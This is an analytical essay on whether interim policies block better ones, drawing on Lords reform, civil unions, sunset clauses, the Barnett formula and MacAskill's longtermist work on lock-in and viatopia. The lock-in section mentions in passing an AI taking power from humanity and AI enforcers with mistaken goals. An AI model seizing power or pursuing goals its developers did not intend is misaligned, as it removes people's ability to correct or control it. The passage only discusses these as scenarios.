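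Refusing the reform did not bring abolition closer. Hereditary peers kept their votes for another thirty years. Labour lost the 1983 election heavily under Foot, with a manifesto that promised to abolish the Lords and, as an interim measure, to introduce a bill removing most of the chamber's powers.

In 1999 Tony Blair's Labour government removed most hereditary peers from the House of Lords. *House of Lords Act 1999*, a short history by Politics.co.uk, reports that 667 lost their seats. The government let 92 stay as a compromise with the Conservatives in the Lords, and when one of the 92 left, other hereditary peers elected a replacement. Ministers said that the 92 would go only after a second stage of reform. They presented this as a guarantee that the second stage would happen, because an arrangement so hard to defend was supposed to keep up the pressure for a better one.

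The 92 House of Lords seats kept for hereditary peers, which Public Sector Executive calls a temporary measure, lasted for more than 26 years. The House of Commons voted in principle for an elected upper chamber in 2007, but no law followed. In 2012 the coalition government dropped a bill for a mostly elected chamber after many Conservative members rebelled.

Keir Starmer's government introduced a bill in September 2024 to end hereditary peers' right to sit in the House of Lords. The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* became law on March 18, 2026, and the House of Lords Library says that right ended with the parliamentary session on April 29. The act did not bring the promised second stage of reform, and it left the chamber unelected. According to the New Law Journal, questions about retirement ages, attendance and the role of bishops were still open, and the government had signaled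 that further reform would probably be incremental.

A retirement age may come next. In July 2026 a Lords committee proposed one that would start at 85 and fall in yearly steps to 80. UK Parliament's *Peers* (2026) reports that, excluding bishops, the phased version would remove 147 current members in its first year, starting in July 2029, while an immediate limit of 80 would remove 250 at the same date. Someone who wants an elected chamber could welcome either version as progress, or fear that a smaller and younger appointed chamber would be easier to defend.

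Foot's mechanism has some support. The political scientist Meg Russell has argued that the 1999 reform made the Lords more confident in challenging governments, because the chamber seemed more legitimate without most of its hereditary members. That doesn't show that the reform prevented abolition, which had not happened in the thirty years before 1999 either.

Calls for larger changes have also continued since April 2026. Opher (2026), in *Reform of the House of Lords is long overdue*, urged action in October, and PoliticsHome's *The public must have their say on House of Lords reform* (2026) argued that after a century of debate in the Lords it was the public's turn. Brake (2026), in *Starmer's Lords legacy is his leadership in microcosm*, complained that bold promises had produced disjointed results. The Labour politician Andy Burnham has proposed wholesale reform. Horne (2026), in *The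 Challenge of Lords Reform*, opposes this and prefers incremental change, arguing that the current members are good at revising laws. These are committed writers and politicians, so their views show that the debate continues but not how much the wider public cares.

We can't tell from the historical record whether partial reform blocked abolition, but the record suggests that leaving an obvious flaw in an interim measure is a poor way to guarantee the next step, because people can live with the flaw for a long time.

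### Civil unions and same-sex marriage

A *civil union*, or registered partnership, gives a couple some or all of the rights of marriage under another name. When governments began offering civil unions to same-sex couples, some campaigners feared that this would remove the pressure to allow same-sex marriage. Others expected it to get the public used to the idea. Many countries and US states have tried civil unions, so researchers can compare what happened.

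| Country | Registered partnerships | Same-sex marriage | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1989 | 2012 | 23 |
| Netherlands | 1998 | 2001 | 3 |
| France | 1999 | 2013 | 14 |
| Germany | 2001 | 2017 | 16 |
| England and Wales | 2005 | 2014 | 9 |
| Ireland | 2011 | 2015 | 4 |
| Spain | No national law | 2005 | – |
| Portugal | None | 2010 | – |

Denmark took 23 years to move from registered partnerships to marriage for same-sex couples. It waited longest mainly because it introduced partnerships first, and no country allowed same-sex couples to marry until the Netherlands did in 2001. Countries that introduced partnerships later often waited less time because acceptance of same-sex couples was already rising across Western Europe.

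Spain and Portugal legalized same-sex marriage without first passing national partnership laws, and did so before France, Germany and Britain, which had passed them. Partnerships may have delayed marriage in those three countries, but Spain and Portugal also had Socialist governments that wanted the change, and several Spanish regions already had partnership laws. Poland, Romania and Bulgaria had no partnership laws either, and they still did not allow same-sex marriage in 2020. Comparing France with Spain therefore suggests that partnerships delayed marriage, while comparing it with Poland suggests that they helped bring it about.

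In the United States, nine states created civil unions between 2000 and 2013, starting with Vermont. All nine had same-sex marriage before the Supreme Court required it nationwide in June 2015. Legislatures introduced it in six of the nine, and courts did in the other three. Among the other 41 states, legislatures or voters introduced it in only five. So civil unions did not permanently block marriage in these states, and they look like steps toward it.

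This comparison can't show how civil unions affected same-sex marriage, because the nine states that adopted them were more liberal to begin with and would probably have accepted same-sex marriage early anyway. A placebo outcome, one that civil unions can't have caused, shows this difference: by the end of 2021, all nine had ended the death penalty, compared with 14 of the other 41 states.

Vermont and Massachusetts make a closer comparison. In December 1999 Vermont's highest court ruled that same-sex couples must have the same benefits as married ones, but let the legislature choose between marriage and an equivalent. The legislature chose civil unions, and marriage followed nine years later. Massachusetts's highest court ruled for same-sex couples in November 2003, then told legislators that civil unions would not be enough. Couples began to marry there in May 2004. This comparison is the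 best evidence that civil unions delayed marriage, since they gave Vermont a way to comply with its court without allowing marriage.

Even in Vermont, it is uncertain whether same-sex marriage would have come sooner without civil unions. Courts in Hawaii and Alaska had moved towards same-sex marriage in the 1990s, and in 1998 voters in both states changed their constitutions to stop it. If Vermont's court had insisted on marriage in 1999, opponents might have tried the same thing, although Vermont's constitution is slow to amend. Couples in Vermont also had nearly all the rights of marriage under state law during the nine years of civil unions.

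In other states, civil unions helped couples win marriage in court. Connecticut had given same-sex couples the rights of marriage but not the name, and in 2008 its highest court held that this separate status was itself unequal. After a 2013 U.S. Supreme Court decision, New Jersey couples in civil unions could show that the federal government was denying them benefits it gave married couples, and a state judge ordered the state to let them marry. Before the civil-union laws passed, few people who feared or welcomed their effect on public opinion would have guessed that lawsuits would matter so much.

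The evidence rules out the strongest version of the blocking claim, that governments would never extend marriage to same-sex couples who already had civil unions. Civil unions may still have delayed marriage by several years in some places and sped it up in others. Either effect is hard to separate from the rise in public support for same-sex marriage, which went from 27 percent in 1996 to 60 percent in 2015 in Gallup's US polls.

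### A test plan for a new case

Some US states have set voluntary goals for renewable electricity, while others require utilities to supply a fixed share. Virginia adopted a voluntary goal in 2007 and a requirement in 2020. The goal may have delayed the requirement by years or made it easier to adopt. A researcher could test which effect is more common as follows.

1. Define the outcome and the horizon, such as a law requiring at least 25 percent renewable electricity, passed within 15 years of the vote on a voluntary goal.
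2. Compare states where a voluntary goal narrowly passed with states where one narrowly failed. Include every such vote, not only the ones that people remember.
3. Check that opinion polls, party control and lobbying by utilities followed similar paths in both groups during the five years before the vote.
4. Use the break-even rule to decide how large a fall in the chance of a requirement would matter. Suppose the answer is ten percentage points.
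5. Write all this down before looking at what happened after the votes.

The main difficulty is that there are only 50 states. With 25 in each group, a study would be likely to detect a difference only if it were nearly 40 percentage points or more. Telling a 30 percent chance from a 20 percent chance would take about 290 states in each group. The researcher should therefore also study outcomes that happen more often, such as how individual legislators vote on later energy bills, how much utilities spend on lobbying and how many members campaign groups have.

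| What to check | Counts for blocking | Counts against blocking | Counts for neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements within 15 years | Clearly rarer where a goal passed | The data rule out a fall of ten points | The data allow both no effect and a fall of more than ten points |
| Trends before the vote | Similar in both groups | Similar in both groups | Support was already moving apart |
| Strength of the goal | Goals that cover more utilities are followed by fewer requirements | No fall even where the goal covers every utility | No consistent pattern |
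| Minimum wage laws (placebo) | No difference | No difference | The groups differ as much as they do on energy |
| Mechanism | Campaign groups shrink, or legislators cite the goal as a reason to vote against a requirement | Campaign groups grow, or utilities that met the goal stop opposing a requirement | Both happen, or there are no records |

A study with 25 states in each group might estimate a fall of 8 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 32 to a rise of 16. This result belongs in the last column, so neither critics nor supporters of voluntary goals could cite it as proof.

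The checks may also give conflicting results. If requirements are rarer in places that passed goals, but campaign groups grew in those places, complacency is probably not the reason, and the researcher should look at the utilities next. If requirements are rarer in those places after five years but equally common after fifteen, the goals delayed the requirements. The researcher should then compare this delay with the break-even delay before deciding whether the goals did more harm than good.

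## Judging whether the blocking would be permanent

Most arrangements that once looked fixed have ended. Britain closed its last coal power station, Vermont replaced civil unions with marriage, and the hereditary peers lost their last 92 seats in the House of Lords. In cases like these, blocking delays the better solution, and campaigners can compare that delay with the break-even delay. Some philosophers and AI researchers worry about a rarer case, in which the effects of an interim arrangement never end.

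An arrangement can end long before its effects do. An interim government that lasts ten years could have permanent effects if it settles who rules afterwards. A permanent arrangement can also make only a temporary difference, as Vasco Grilo points out in a comment on a forum post by Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* Grilo thinks that campaigning for the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens only brought the change forward by perhaps 3 to 10 years, so the campaigners would have made a temporary difference even if the ban lasts for ever. In the same way, a bad arrangement that lasts for ever hasn't permanently blocked a better one if something equally bad would have become permanent without it.

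### Why permanence can dominate the calculation

*Longtermists* give great moral weight to the far future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) defines the strong form of their view as the claim that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is how they affect the long-term future.

Suppose civilization will last a million years and every year counts equally. An arrangement that makes the world 5 percent worse for a century is as bad as losing five good years. One that makes it 5 percent worse for the whole million years is as bad as losing 50,000. A one in 10,000 chance of the permanent loss is therefore as bad, on average, as the certainty of the temporary one. For someone who discounts future well-being by 1 percent a year, the permanent loss is only about 1.6 times as bad as the temporary one. People who agree on all the facts about an interim arrangement can therefore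 still disagree about how much its permanence matters, because they discount the future differently.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, which the philosopher William MacAskill co-wrote, gives an example in which terrorists could use biological weapons to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also make the future permanently 5 percent worse by reducing cultural and moral diversity and locking in more authoritarian control. On average, the world keeps 99 percent of the future's value without the government and 95 percent with it, so forming the government is a mistake.

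That conclusion depends on the harm being permanent. If the world had some chance of getting rid of such a government within a few centuries, the temporary harm would be negligible on this scale. Forming the government would then be right as long as the chance of permanent harm was below 20 percent.

### The argument that effects wash out

An action's effects *wash out* by some date if the action makes no predictable difference, or only a negligible one, to how good the world is after that date. Hutchinson has a strong intuition that the effects of nearly everything people do wash out, often within years. Sceptics about lasting effects usually make an exception for human extinction, and conclude that longtermists should concentrate on preventing it.

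MacAskill disputes this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay in his collection *Better Futures* (2025), because he thinks extinction is less special than it looks. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilization. Even if none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If he is right, preventing extinction would mostly determine who lives in this part of the universe, not whether anyone does.

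An AI that took power from humanity would probably go on to build a civilization too, so anyone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the far future has already judged that one lasting civilization would be worse than another. MacAskill sees no good reason to make that judgment but refuse to make similar ones, such as whether it would be better for the United States or China to dominate the world. This is a fair point against sceptics who worry about AI takeover, but it doesn't show that anything else lasts, and a sceptic could instead become consistent by no longer making an exception for AI.

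To answer that sceptic, he needs effects that could easily not have happened, are likely to last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's life, and predictably change how good one should expect the future to be. He calls this *persistent path-dependence*.

He prefers this term to "lock-in", which suggests a state that nobody can leave. But a dictator might be able to change society and never want to. Society might also keep changing while its long-run prospects still depended on one early event. He therefore favors a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will finally turn out falls greatly. This definition covers more than the kind of lock-in described for railways and reactors, and it has no sharp boundary.

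### What could make effects last

Societies have always changed, but MacAskill thinks the causes of change could run out, much as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably and then settles. He expects *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can, to speed up technological progress so much that several of these causes could disappear within decades.

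| What usually ends an arrangement | What might prevent that | What could still bring change |
|---|---|---|
| Later officials reinterpret or ignore the rules | AI systems that enforce a constitution | The AI has the wrong goal or misreads a new situation |
| Rulers die | Very long lives, or digital copies of a ruler | Rulers who live for centuries may change their minds |
| New generations reject old values | People or AI systems designed to hold those values | The designers disagree, or leave room for doubt |
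| Rivals compete or invade | One dominant power | That power divides or gives up control |
| Conquerors redistribute resources | Settlements in space that are easy to defend | Trade, gifts and the spread of ideas |
| Inventions upset the balance of power | A point at which little remains to invent | Nobody knows how far away that point is |

In the first and most detailed mechanism, a dominant power would train an AI to understand a constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. The power would keep copies of the AI in several places and either put it in charge of the police and armed forces or build military and police robots that obey the constitution. As later AI systems learned and changed, the original could check that they still had the same goal, as if Americans could ask James Madison what he had meant. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could verify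 what the other's AI systems would do.

All of this requires developers to give an AI a goal and know that they have succeeded. If they can't, the constitution may last but mean something its founders never intended. The effect would still be persistent, but nobody could have predicted it.

Death has ended many dictatorships, but AI could let a dictator's rule continue after he dies. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely and filling the government, police and army with copies. People could also pass on their values by choosing the preferences of the AI systems they build, and perhaps of their own children. A dictator whose subjects all sincerely approved of the regime would not need to spy on them. Even in a democracy, moral progress might end if a generation designed its successors to agree with it, since that progress may happen partly because children grow up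 to disagree with their parents. Some people might also fix their own beliefs, for example by making themselves unable to doubt a religion.

One country or alliance might come to dominate because a small lead in AI quickly grows into a large one. A world government would face no foreign competitors, so it would lose one of the usual pressures to reform. In space, distance might let even a weak group defend a star system against a strong one, and then the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. Whoever was richest or most powerful when the stars were divided would keep that advantage. MacAskill accepts that secure borders alone would not lock in a society's values, because ideas could still cross them. Hutchinson raises another doubt, which is that faster spacecraft launched later could overtake the first ones.

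Space settlement could have lasting effects even if nobody intended them. The other mechanisms mostly need someone who wants to entrench something. People have often tried to make their values permanent, but until now their successors have usually disagreed with them. MacAskill cites the crusade of 1209 to 1229 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 of them. The sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. His example of Mary I's attempt to restore Catholicism in England is better evidence for the sceptics. She burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Mass, but Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later.

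Technology could also upset plans rather than protect them. Hutchinson notes that past technological breakthroughs have shifted power and undone earlier efforts, and AGI would bring many breakthroughs quickly. MacAskill replies that the upheaval will end. If so, arrangements made before or during it may not survive, and those in place afterwards matter most.

### What a one-third fall in variance means

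MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power. *Variance* measures how widely possible outcomes spread around their average. This estimate is his own judgment, and others could reasonably choose very different figures.

If V is the value of the future and C is what happens this century, then

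Var(V) = E[Var(V | C)] + Var(E[V | C])

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that will remain, on average, after the century ends. The second term measures how much the century's events change the value people should expect. If the first term is two thirds of the total, the second is one third.

Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, and possible futures are worth 40 on average, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 30. If the century can go in only two ways, each equally likely, people at the end of it should expect the future to be worth about 57 after one and 23 after the other.

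A fall in variance need not change the average. The average of 57 and 23 is still 40, so MacAskill's estimate gives no reason to think that the century will make the future worse. The estimate matters to people who can change the odds. Raising the chance of the better path from 50 to 51 percent adds about 0.35 to the average. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds about 0.4 if extinction is worth nothing, so the two are similarly valuable in this example.

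Some of the fall may also come from learning facts that no one can change, such as whether spacecraft can reach distant galaxies. People's choices this century could therefore settle at most one third of the uncertainty.

Changing the odds also requires knowing which path is better. MacAskill makes a good case that dictatorship is the worse path, since people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be cruel, and a dictator never has to listen to moral criticism. His case about very long lives is weaker, because rulers who live for centuries might entrench their prejudices or might grow wiser than anyone can in eighty years. Longer lives could therefore have large and lasting effects without giving anyone today a reason to promote or prevent them.

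In a May 2026 reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill put the chance that some event by 2100 will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilization at more than 50 percent. He put the chance of an event that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars at under 1 percent. He conceded that the first figure falls if the effect has to be predictable, but he didn't think it would fall enough to change the comparison. In *Weak point in most important century*, a writer who finds lock-in plausible calls their own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

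### Lock-in escape velocity

An interim government could make its power permanent in stages. It might expect to rule for 10 years, use them to make another 20 very likely, then use those 20 to secure a further 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The name comes from the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine extended life expectancy faster than they aged, even without a complete cure for aging.

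Whether the government lasts depends on how quickly its chance of losing power falls. The table compares four invented patterns.

| Chance of losing power in each term | Still in power after 10 terms | After 100 terms | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 35% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 10% divided by the number of the term (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on) | 74% | 59% | 0% |
| Halves each time, but never falls below 1% | 78% | 31% | 0% |
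| Halves each time without limit | 81% | 81% | 81% |

After ten terms, the last three governments look almost equally secure. But only the last has any chance of ruling for ever, because its chances of losing power add up to a finite total (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on comes to 20 percent). MacAskill states the general condition in a footnote. If h(t) is the yearly rate at which an arrangement that has lasted until time t comes to an end, it can last for ever only if

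∫ h(t) dt < ∞

over all future time. Roughly, the yearly risk has to fall faster than 1/t. A government ten times as old must be more than ten times as safe each year.

An arrangement can matter enormously without lasting for ever. In MacAskill's example, each term is twice as long as the last, so ten terms cover 10,230 years. A government with a 10 percent chance of losing power in every term would have a 35 percent chance of lasting that long. But to keep the risk at 10 percent per term, the yearly risk would have to fall from about 1 percent in the first term to 0.002 percent in the tenth, which lasts 5,120 years. If some danger that no ruler could reduce had a one in a thousand chance of ending the government each year, the government would have only a 0.004 percent chance of lasting 10,230 years, though it would still last 1,000 years on average.

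The argument therefore depends on whether the new technologies would remove nearly every danger to an arrangement or only most of them. We can't settle this by looking at past governments, because none has lasted long enough to show such a fall in risk and none had the technologies that might cause it.

MacAskill also concludes that if each period of power can secure the next, the point of no return may come before the technologies for permanent control exist. His example is the US Constitution, which has preserved some of its founders' liberal values for more than two centuries. If the United States led the world into the age of AGI and built those values into institutions that AI enforced, the founders would have shaped the very long run without having any such technology themselves. An interim arrangement that would normally disappear in fifty years could likewise have permanent effects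 if it were in force when such institutions were built.

### Viatopia

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), another essay by MacAskill, proposes an aim for this period. A *viatopia* is a society that is not yet ideal but is on track to become nearly as good as possible, even if nobody knows what such a society would look like. He compares it to higher ground for people lost in the wilderness, who know they need a better view but not where to go.

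He presents viatopia as an alternative to two older approaches. Utopians aim for an ideal society, and later generations have usually found their ideals repellent. People who solve one urgent problem at a time avoid that mistake, but he thinks they will have no way to set priorities when AGI brings many huge problems at once. This is close to the dispute between Simmons and Sen, and a viatopia is meant to keep Simmons's concern with direction without requiring anyone to know what the ideal society is.

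A viatopia by definition can't block the better outcome, because a society that got stuck would not have been on track. But the definition doesn't help people in an intermediate society tell whether they live in a viatopia, since they can't see where their society leads and have to rely on features they can observe. MacAskill's provisional list of such features includes wealth, scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. He also wants many futures to remain possible, and enough stability that the structures protecting all this "cannot be easily overturned".

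The last two features conflict. A rule that protects open debate has to survive attempts to repeal it, including by people who sincerely believe they have found something better. If the people who wrote the rule made a mistake, such as leaving out AI systems that turn out to have feelings, the same protection would preserve the mistake. A viatopia is itself an interim arrangement, and it could become permanent like any other.

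Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests reducing this danger by keeping the first measures short. When AI begins to improve very rapidly, the leading country could pause development for one month. Its leaders might then see that they need another month, and later several more. Governments might also agree on a world constitution that lasts only a year. The people making each decision would know more than anyone does now, and nobody would have to win support for a long pause at the start.

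This is escape velocity used for a good purpose, and the same arithmetic applies. If leaders have an 80 percent chance of extending the pause each month, it will last five months on average and have only about a 9 percent chance of reaching a year. For a long period of reflection, each extension has to make the next more likely. Reflection might do that by revealing new questions. But a temporary constitution also creates winners, who may vote to renew it for the same reason that Hellman's bankers opposed further reform. An observer who saw only the renewals could not tell which of these was causing them. MacAskill warns in the same essay that minimal norms could lead step by step to a deeper lock-in.

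Provisional arrangements sometimes give way to permanent ones as planned. MacAskill cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. But they had far less at stake than the drafters of a world constitution would.

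*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, objects that he and his movement claim the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. Viatopia partly addresses this objection because it leaves the final choice to later people, but someone still has to choose which structures to protect from being overturned.

### The costs of leaving everything open

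One reader of MacAskill's newsletter, which Forethought publishes, suggested that society should never give a final answer about how to live, even after eons. MacAskill's earlier book leaned in a similar direction. In a passage that *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes, he preferred open-minded values to narrow ones if lock-in was going to happen anyway, but thought it would be even better to eliminate the risk of lock-in.

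While the choice stays open, however, people go without a good arrangement they could have had, and any dangers of an unsettled world continue. Suppose that settling on an arrangement now would secure a future worth 60 out of 100. If people waited a century, they would learn enough to reach 80, but they would run some risk of a catastrophe that leaves nothing. Waiting is better only if that risk is below 25 percent. If waiting would raise the result only to 63, the risk would have to be below about 5 percent.

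Waiting can also end badly without a catastrophe, because keeping the future open lets anyone shape it. MacAskill notes that refusing to lock in one's values could look reckless if fascists might take over later. Stopping them may require surveillance or concentrated force, which could also become permanent. Postponing a treaty on space has a similar risk. Later negotiators would know more and might have better advice from AI, but by then one country might be strong enough to ignore them.

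A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that most harmful lock-ins with predictable effects would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. If that is right, people should worry about a few disastrous arrangements and can safely settle many lesser questions.

### Estimating the chance in a particular case

Suppose governments adopt an interim rule that whoever reaches an asteroid first may keep it. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that there is a 50 percent chance the rule is still in force when large-scale settlement of space becomes possible. If it is, there is a 40 percent chance that powerful countries extend it to the stars instead of replacing it. If they do, there is a 50 percent chance that the resulting division lasts. Multiplying these gives a 10 percent chance of a permanent effect. But without any rule, the strongest countries might take what they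 could reach, with an 8 percent chance of an equally bad and lasting division. The interim rule therefore raises the chance of permanent harm by two percentage points, and its critics should compare that increase with the good the rule does.

Each of these numbers is open to dispute, and a longtermist who values the stars highly enough could reject the rule over a much smaller difference. But an equally small chance of a permanent benefit, such as a fair and lasting treaty that would not otherwise exist, should count just as much in the rule's favor.

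For most interim measures, at least one event in the chain needed for a permanent block has a probability close to zero. A weak permit market might delay a carbon tax for decades, but new generations of voters would still replace old ones, governments would lose elections, and engineers would invent cheaper sources of power. Anyone who says that such a measure would block the better one forever should be able to explain what would prevent all of these changes.

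## Designing interim measures that keep the better option open

An arrangement that any government could end may still last for decades. British ministers still use the Barnett formula, the 1978 stopgap for funding Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, although no act of Parliament requires them to.

### Why a stopgap lasted

The Institute for Government's *Barnett formula* explains that each devolved nation gets the previous year's grant plus a population share of any new spending on comparable services in England. If the Treasury gives the culture department another £100 million, Scotland gets about £7.7 million, because 81 percent of that department's spending counts as comparable and Scotland's population is 9.52 percent of England's. The Treasury never recalculates the original grant, so Scotland still benefits from its higher spending in the 1970s.

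Joel Barnett, the minister who devised the formula, later told a House of Lords committee that he "thought it might last a year or two". The committee's chairman quoted him in a debate, the House of Lords' *Barnett Formula* (2010), and added that Treasury officials had been assessing each nation's needs at the same time. Their conclusions apparently never reached ministers. UK Parliament's *Lords Committee says Barnett Formula arbitrary and unfair* (2009) reports that in 2009 the committee recommended that an independent commission set the grants according to need. The Labour government refused, and the coalition that followed said any change had to wait until the public finances were stable. In July 2025 a Treasury minister said in the House of Commons' *Barnett Formula* (2025) that there were no plans to review the formula, and called it "simple and efficient".

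The formula stays in place unless ministers act, and it spares them a yearly negotiation. Grants based on need would probably also mean less money for Scotland. Governments have therefore patched the formula instead of replacing it. Wales now has a funding floor of 115 percent of English spending per person, and since 2024 Northern Ireland has received extra money when its funding falls below 124 percent. These patches give both nations part of what a needs-based system would give them, but they may also weaken demand for replacing the formula. According to EconoTimes' *Northern Ireland Minister Says U.K. Budget Falls Short of Funding Need* (2026), Northern Ireland's finance minister said in November that the region was still underfunded.

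It is less clear that the Barnett formula blocked a better system. Scottish ministers had for decades negotiated extra money on top of a formula from 1888, and without Barnett's formula they might have continued to do so. But Barnett was wrong to expect a later government to replace his formula, because nothing forced any government to decide.

### Safeguards and their costs

The right safeguard depends on how the interim measure might block the better solution.

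| How the measure might block | Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes the status quo for later bargaining | An expiry date | The measure may lapse with nothing to replace it, and investors can't rely on it |
| Every improvement needs a new majority | Scheduled tightening | Opponents fight the first law harder, and the schedule may prove wrong |
| It removes powers that stricter rules need | A minimum standard that allows stricter rules | Companies face different rules in different places |
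| Researchers move to the interim technology | Continued funding for the long-run alternative | The money may go to the wrong technology |
| Owners defend long-lived equipment or permits | Limits on how long these last | The interim measure becomes more expensive |
| People think it has solved the problem | A plain statement of how little it achieves | Its sponsors can claim less credit |

### Expiry dates

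A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. In *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses*, Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues distinguish it from a *review clause*, which requires only an evaluation. A review clause might have changed little about the Barnett formula, since the Lords committee reviewed it and ministers ignored the result.

In the earlier example from Buisseret and Bernhardt's bargaining model, an ally with a veto will accept nothing stricter than −3 once the reformer takes a weak law at −1. If the weak law expires and the status quo returns to 1, the ally will accept a law as strict as −5. The reformer gets the weak law now and has the same prospects later as if they had held out, so accepting an expiring law is always better for them than refusing it.

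A weak law with an expiry date isn't always better than a permanent one. If the reformer keeps the power to propose, the expiry date cuts their second-period loss from 9 to 1 when the next veto player is an ally, but raises it from 25 to 49 when the next veto player is an opponent. The expiry date is worth having only if the chance of an ally is above 75 percent, so a reformer who expects to lose influence should prefer a permanent law.

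Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist* that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel had expired. This contradicts critics of sunset clauses, who often assume that legislators routinely renew temporary laws. Temporary laws also became more common, rising from 3.49 percent of new laws in the first Israeli parliament to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth.

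American experience is less encouraging. Many US states have laws that close government agencies unless the legislature renews them. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that early reviews probably removed some agencies of little value, after which the others learned how to survive and the reviews became routine. Congress also puts expiry dates on tax provisions, which can make a law look cheaper than it will be if Congress later extends them. Auerbach and Gale (2025), in *Then and Now*, estimate that federal debt will reach 183 percent of GDP in 2054 under the 2025 tax and spending law as written, and 199 percent if its temporary provisions become permanent. In *An Update on The Federal Budget Outlook* (2026), they treat extending the temporary tax provisions as current policy.

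These cases don't provide a general renewal rate. A law for a passing emergency has few defenders once the emergency is over, while a tax cut has beneficiaries who will lobby to keep it. The Israeli figure is therefore weak evidence that a measure with organized beneficiaries would end on time. It also doesn't show how often something better replaced the laws that expired.

Which parts of an interim measure expire matters as much as when they expire. If a whole permit market expires, polluters can wait for it to end. If only the free permits expire and the cap stays, polluters will have to buy permits unless they can persuade legislators to act. The second design keeps the cap's protection while removing the concession that might block reform.

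Bills with expiry dates may also be more likely to pass, according to earlier research cited in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022). But expiry dates make planning harder, and Schler (2025) lists new temporary rules among the ways the 2025 law made the US tax system worse. Suppose a company spends $100 million on equipment that earns $14 million a year while a subsidy lasts. A ten-year subsidy returns $140 million. A five-year subsidy with an even chance of renewal for another five returns $105 million on average, but half the time the company loses $30 million. Many companies would not invest on those terms. Legislators may therefore want short subsidies for the interim technology, to discourage investment in it, and long ones for the long-run alternative.

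### Keeping stricter rules possible

A law with scheduled tightening becomes stricter unless somebody changes it. The cap in the 2009 climate bill would have fallen until 2050. The cap in the European Union's permit market fell each year from 2013 by 1.74 percent of a fixed baseline, and the EU later raised the yearly cut to 2.2 percent and then 4.3 percent.

Legislators can also keep postponing a schedule. A 1997 US law required automatic cuts in payments to doctors from Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, when spending exceeded a target. Congress overrode the cuts 17 times from 2003 until it abolished the rule in 2015. Doctors had a strong interest in stopping the cuts, and few people had as much reason to defend them. A falling cap has some defenders, because companies with spare permits gain when permits become scarce. So a schedule is more likely to survive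 if somebody profits from each step.

A minimum standard leaves other authorities free to go further. The US federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, but about 30 states have set higher ones, which they could not have done if the federal figure had also been a maximum. The Waxman-Markey bill would have overridden some stronger state climate laws, and proposals for Congress to override state AI laws raise the same issue. Companies may support a weak national law mainly to avoid fifty different state laws, so a bill can lose votes if it drops the override.

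Limits on sunk investment can be expensive. In the earlier example, electricity from a gas plant costs $60 per megawatt-hour, including $25 for building the plant, while clean power costs $70 when the plant opens. Suppose the $25 is based on the plant running for 40 years. If the government licenses it for only 30, the owner has to recover the same money over fewer years, and the price rises to about $68, leaving interest aside. With a 20-year license it rises to $85, and nobody would build the plant. That may be the right result if clean power would take its place, but not if an old coal plant would keep running instead.

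Continued funding for the long-run alternative helps when the interim technology draws researchers away from it. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a carbon tax and a large enough subsidy for clean research made cheap gas beneficial. But legislators can cut the funding and keep the interim measure, as Congress did with clean energy and gas in 2025.

A plain statement of what the measure won't do is easy to write, and in one of the 2019 experiments, support for a carbon tax recovered when people learned how little a green-energy default would achieve. Politicians may still resist making such a statement because they want credit for solving the problem.

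### Choosing early steps that remove obstacles

Most of these safeguards limit the harm from a step already chosen. *Policy sequencing* means choosing the first step for its effect on later ones. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017) observed in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* that most policies supporting green technology came before carbon prices. In California and the European Union, the early policies reduced costs and created businesses that wanted emissions to fall.

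Michael Pahle and colleagues turned this observation into a method in 2018. Policy-makers start with the strict policy they eventually want, ask what prevents it now, and choose a step that weakens that obstacle. Legal Planet's *What stands in the way becomes the way* (2018), a post by one of Pahle's co-authors, lists cost, the distribution of gains and losses, and weak institutions or veto points among the obstacles. The method also covers the fear that other countries will do nothing. The first step might be research funding if clean technology is too expensive, or a subsidy that builds a clean industry if nobody will lobby for a carbon price. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) argues that winning political support of this kind should generally come first.

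An interim measure may also work only if a later one follows. When Germany was planning coal plant closures, PIK's *Overcoming barriers for climate policy* reported advice to link them to higher carbon prices in the next decade. In a permit market, closing a coal plant frees permits that other polluters can use, so the closure may not reduce total emissions unless the government also tightens the market.

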